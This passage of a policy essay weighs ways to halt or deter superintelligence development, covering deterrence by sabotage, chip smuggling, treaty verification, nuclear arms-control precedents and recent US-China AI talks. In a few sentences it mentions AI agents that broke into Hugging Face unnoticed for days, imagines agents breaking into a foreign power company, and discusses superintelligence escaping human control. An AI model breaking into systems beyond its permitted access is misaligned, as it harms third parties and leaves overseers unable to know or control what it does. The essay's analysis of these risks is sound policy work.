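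Their plan would also leave the chips in place, so a country that quit the agreement could quickly resume large training runs, and other countries would have little time to respond. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might extend that time to a decade or more, but the world would lose the use of existing AI.

The halt also shares a weakness with Barnett's plan. If a current model can automate much of AI research, governments would have to control how people run models too, which Scher and colleagues concede would take more invasive measures.

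### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect countries to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking one another because each could retaliate.

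On this reasoning, a country that makes a rapid bid for superintelligence endangers everyone if it loses control of the system, and could dominate its rivals if it keeps control. Both outcomes give the rivals a reason to stop the project, first with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs and, if those fail, by physically attacking the data centers. A government that expects this response has little to gain from trying.

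No treaty or trust between rivals is necessary because each country would be acting to protect itself. A country would only need to find its rival's project and be able to damage it. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already close to this situation. To make it more stable, the researchers propose that governments announce in advance how they would escalate, open their data centers to some outside scrutiny, and build them far from cities. They also propose keeping AI chips away from terrorists and small hostile states.

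Finding the project could be difficult. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that this kind of deterrence has an "observability problem". Spies can see a large data center, but an improvement in algorithms may leave no visible trace, and a training run can look much like ordinary work from the outside. OpenAI took days to learn what its own agents had done to Hugging Face. A foreign intelligence service would probably know less about an American company's computers than the company does, so it might miss a real danger or attack a harmless project.

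Attacking a data center in the United States or China could start a war between nuclear powers. Cyberattacks are less provocative, but the victim might blame the wrong country or mistake an attempt to stop a training run for the start of a larger attack. Building data centers away from cities would reduce deaths from a missile strike, but the strike would still be unacceptable to the country it hit.

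States also lack a clear threshold for attacking. AI improves gradually, without an event as recognizable as a nuclear explosion. If China treated the acceleration METR found at Anthropic as a bid for dominance, it would already have grounds for sabotage. If it waited for a tenfold speed-up, it might act too late. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining these thresholds among the problems with no tidy solution.

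Past sabotage has mostly delayed programs rather than ended them. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its nuclear program in secret. A threatened AI project might also spread its computing over more sites and keep spare copies of its models, which would make the project harder to monitor later.

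MAIM has one advantage over a treaty, which is that it can work between governments that distrust each other completely. The proposed halt also relies on the same threat as a last resort, but its members would have agreed beforehand on what counts as a violation and would have inspectors to help establish whether one had happened. That would make a country less likely to attack by mistake and its rival less likely to be surprised.

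### Smuggled chips

Both plans depend on knowing where AI chips are. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the rules. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), it was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China this way.

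Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang maintained that the company had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Huang's testimony is good evidence that smuggling happens, because he had a strong incentive to deny it, but it does not show how many chips were smuggled.

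In a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Even the low figure matters for the proposed caps, because a thousand chips working at the rate assumed above could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about a month.

A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet, so only data crosses a border. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted this as well, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the most advanced Nvidia chip China could still buy with a license was the H200, and that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own.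 He thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", which would mean that China needs foreign chips for some time. If he is wrong, American export controls will matter less, and the United States will need China's help to count the chips in Chinese data centers.

This record is stronger evidence against unilateral controls, including those in the Sanders-Casar bill, than against a treaty. The Chinese government now has no reason to stop chips from coming in. Under the proposed halt, it would have promised to help find them, and smugglers would have to hide from both governments. The main danger would then be one of the governments hiding chips itself.

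### What inspectors could verify now

Governments could start on some of the monitoring immediately, but other parts need tools that do not yet exist.

| What to check | Possible in December 2026? | What governments would have to build |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the largest data centers | Mostly, from satellite images, power use and business records | A right to inspect suspected secret sites |
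| Production of advanced chips | Largely, because few factories make them | Shared records, including from Chinese factories |
| Location of chips already sold | Only in part | A worldwide count, backed by surprise inspections |
| Whether chips are training a model or running one | Perhaps, with inspectors on site | Tamper-resistant monitors that both countries trust |
| Whether anyone is doing banned research | Not reliably | Interviews, protection for whistleblowers and a workable definition |
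| Whether every copy of a model is gone | No | A method that nobody has invented |

Scher and colleagues consider remote monitoring of data centers immature, though it sounds easier than stationing inspectors in them. An owner could refuse to install the monitoring software, and nobody could compel them to without knowing where the chips were. In 2027, two governments that distrusted each other could probably confirm that neither was building an enormous new data center. But unless they let foreign inspectors in, they could not yet confirm that a known data center was being used only as its owner claimed.

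### What arms control achieved

Nuclear agreements show that countries can limit a dangerous technology for decades, though imperfectly. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is part of the reason, along with American security guarantees to allies and the difficulty of making bomb material.

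Some members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have cheated. Iraq ran a secret weapons program while inspectors visited the sites it had declared, and the inspectors learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The system improved only after failures, when inspectors won wider access in many countries. A ban on superintelligence might not survive a similar failure if one successful violation were enough to cause a catastrophe.

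The Biological Weapons Convention is a worse precedent. It took effect in 1975 without an inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded a weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. Russia admitted this only in 1992. Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly because it feared inspections would expose military and commercial secrets. AI companies would raise the same concern about inspectors in their data centers.

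Training a frontier AI model takes large buildings that use a lot of electricity, as enriching uranium does. A finished model is more like a germ, because one small copy is enough to make many more. Limits on training therefore have much better precedents than limits on models or ideas that already exist.

The most encouraging precedent for inspections is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. They destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each country let the other's inspectors live beside one of its missile factories for 13 years. The treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of violating it. Each country also kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so neither gave up its main source of security. A government that believed superintelligence would decide the balance of power would be giving up much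 more by accepting limits on it.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, though not about stopping its development. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House named the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use that term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The dialogue covers AI in general, and *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

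The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could help with approval rules, since evaluators in both countries are short of good tests, but it would not limit what either country builds.

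The incident channel could be useful in a case like the Hugging Face break-in. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, China might mistake it for a government attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. Berkowitz notes that the governments had not made clear which incidents would qualify or what they would tell each other. A government also can't warn about an incident it doesn't know about, so the channel would go unused if the company responsible found out late or decided it had no duty to report.

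Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. Xinhua's report does not mention this agreement, so the evidence for it comes mainly from the American side. Neither Xinhua's report nor AsiaOne's mentions a formal session of the dialogue, which the governments had planned for November.

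Events that same week showed that the two governments are far from a halt. Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, and the new chip restrictions took effect while the leaders were preparing to meet. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expected the leaders to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

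China's stated position goes beyond talks with Washington to include global rules. In September a foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports. These statements favor international rules more than Kratsios's position at the Security Council did. But governments often support general principles that they would not let inspectors enforce, and none of these statements mentions a cap on training.

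The talks do resemble the early stages that Scher and colleagues propose, in which governments build confidence before they restrict anything. The United States and the Soviet Union also began with a way to communicate in a crisis, the 1963 hotline agreement, and signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles nine years later. People who expect superintelligence by 2028 would consider that much too slow.

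### Countries outside the deal

An agreement led by the United States and China could be unfair to other countries. Both would stop training larger models, but they already have the best ones and most of the computing power. A country that had never built a leading model would lose the chance to catch up. Mistral, the main French developer, has trained models above the cap and would have to stop training models that large, even though France would initially have no seat on the council.

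The Non-Proliferation Treaty caused the same resentment. It let five recognized nuclear powers keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament, and they still have not disarmed. India called the treaty discriminatory, refused to sign and built its own bomb. The proposed halt is fairer in one respect, because the countries leading it would have to obey the same cap on new training as everyone else. But those countries could change the rules, and countries that refused to join might face sanctions or sabotage.

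Poorer countries might lose the most from delay if better AI would have given them medical care and teaching they could not otherwise afford. They also have the least influence over the race to build advanced AI, and a superintelligence that escaped control would endanger them as much as it would endanger the countries that built it. So they have reasons to want both faster progress and a say in stopping it.

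Scher and colleagues would offer member countries security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The offer would be more convincing if it guaranteed affordable access to the best existing models and gave countries outside the two powers votes on raising or lifting the cap. Scher and colleagues want a small council because more voting members would slow decisions. A single body could act quickly in emergencies and still need a wider vote for permanent changes.

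MAIM is less fair than a treaty, because only countries able to find and damage a rival's data centers would have any influence. Brazil or Nigeria could do little about a dangerous project in California, while under a treaty they could at least ask for an inspection.
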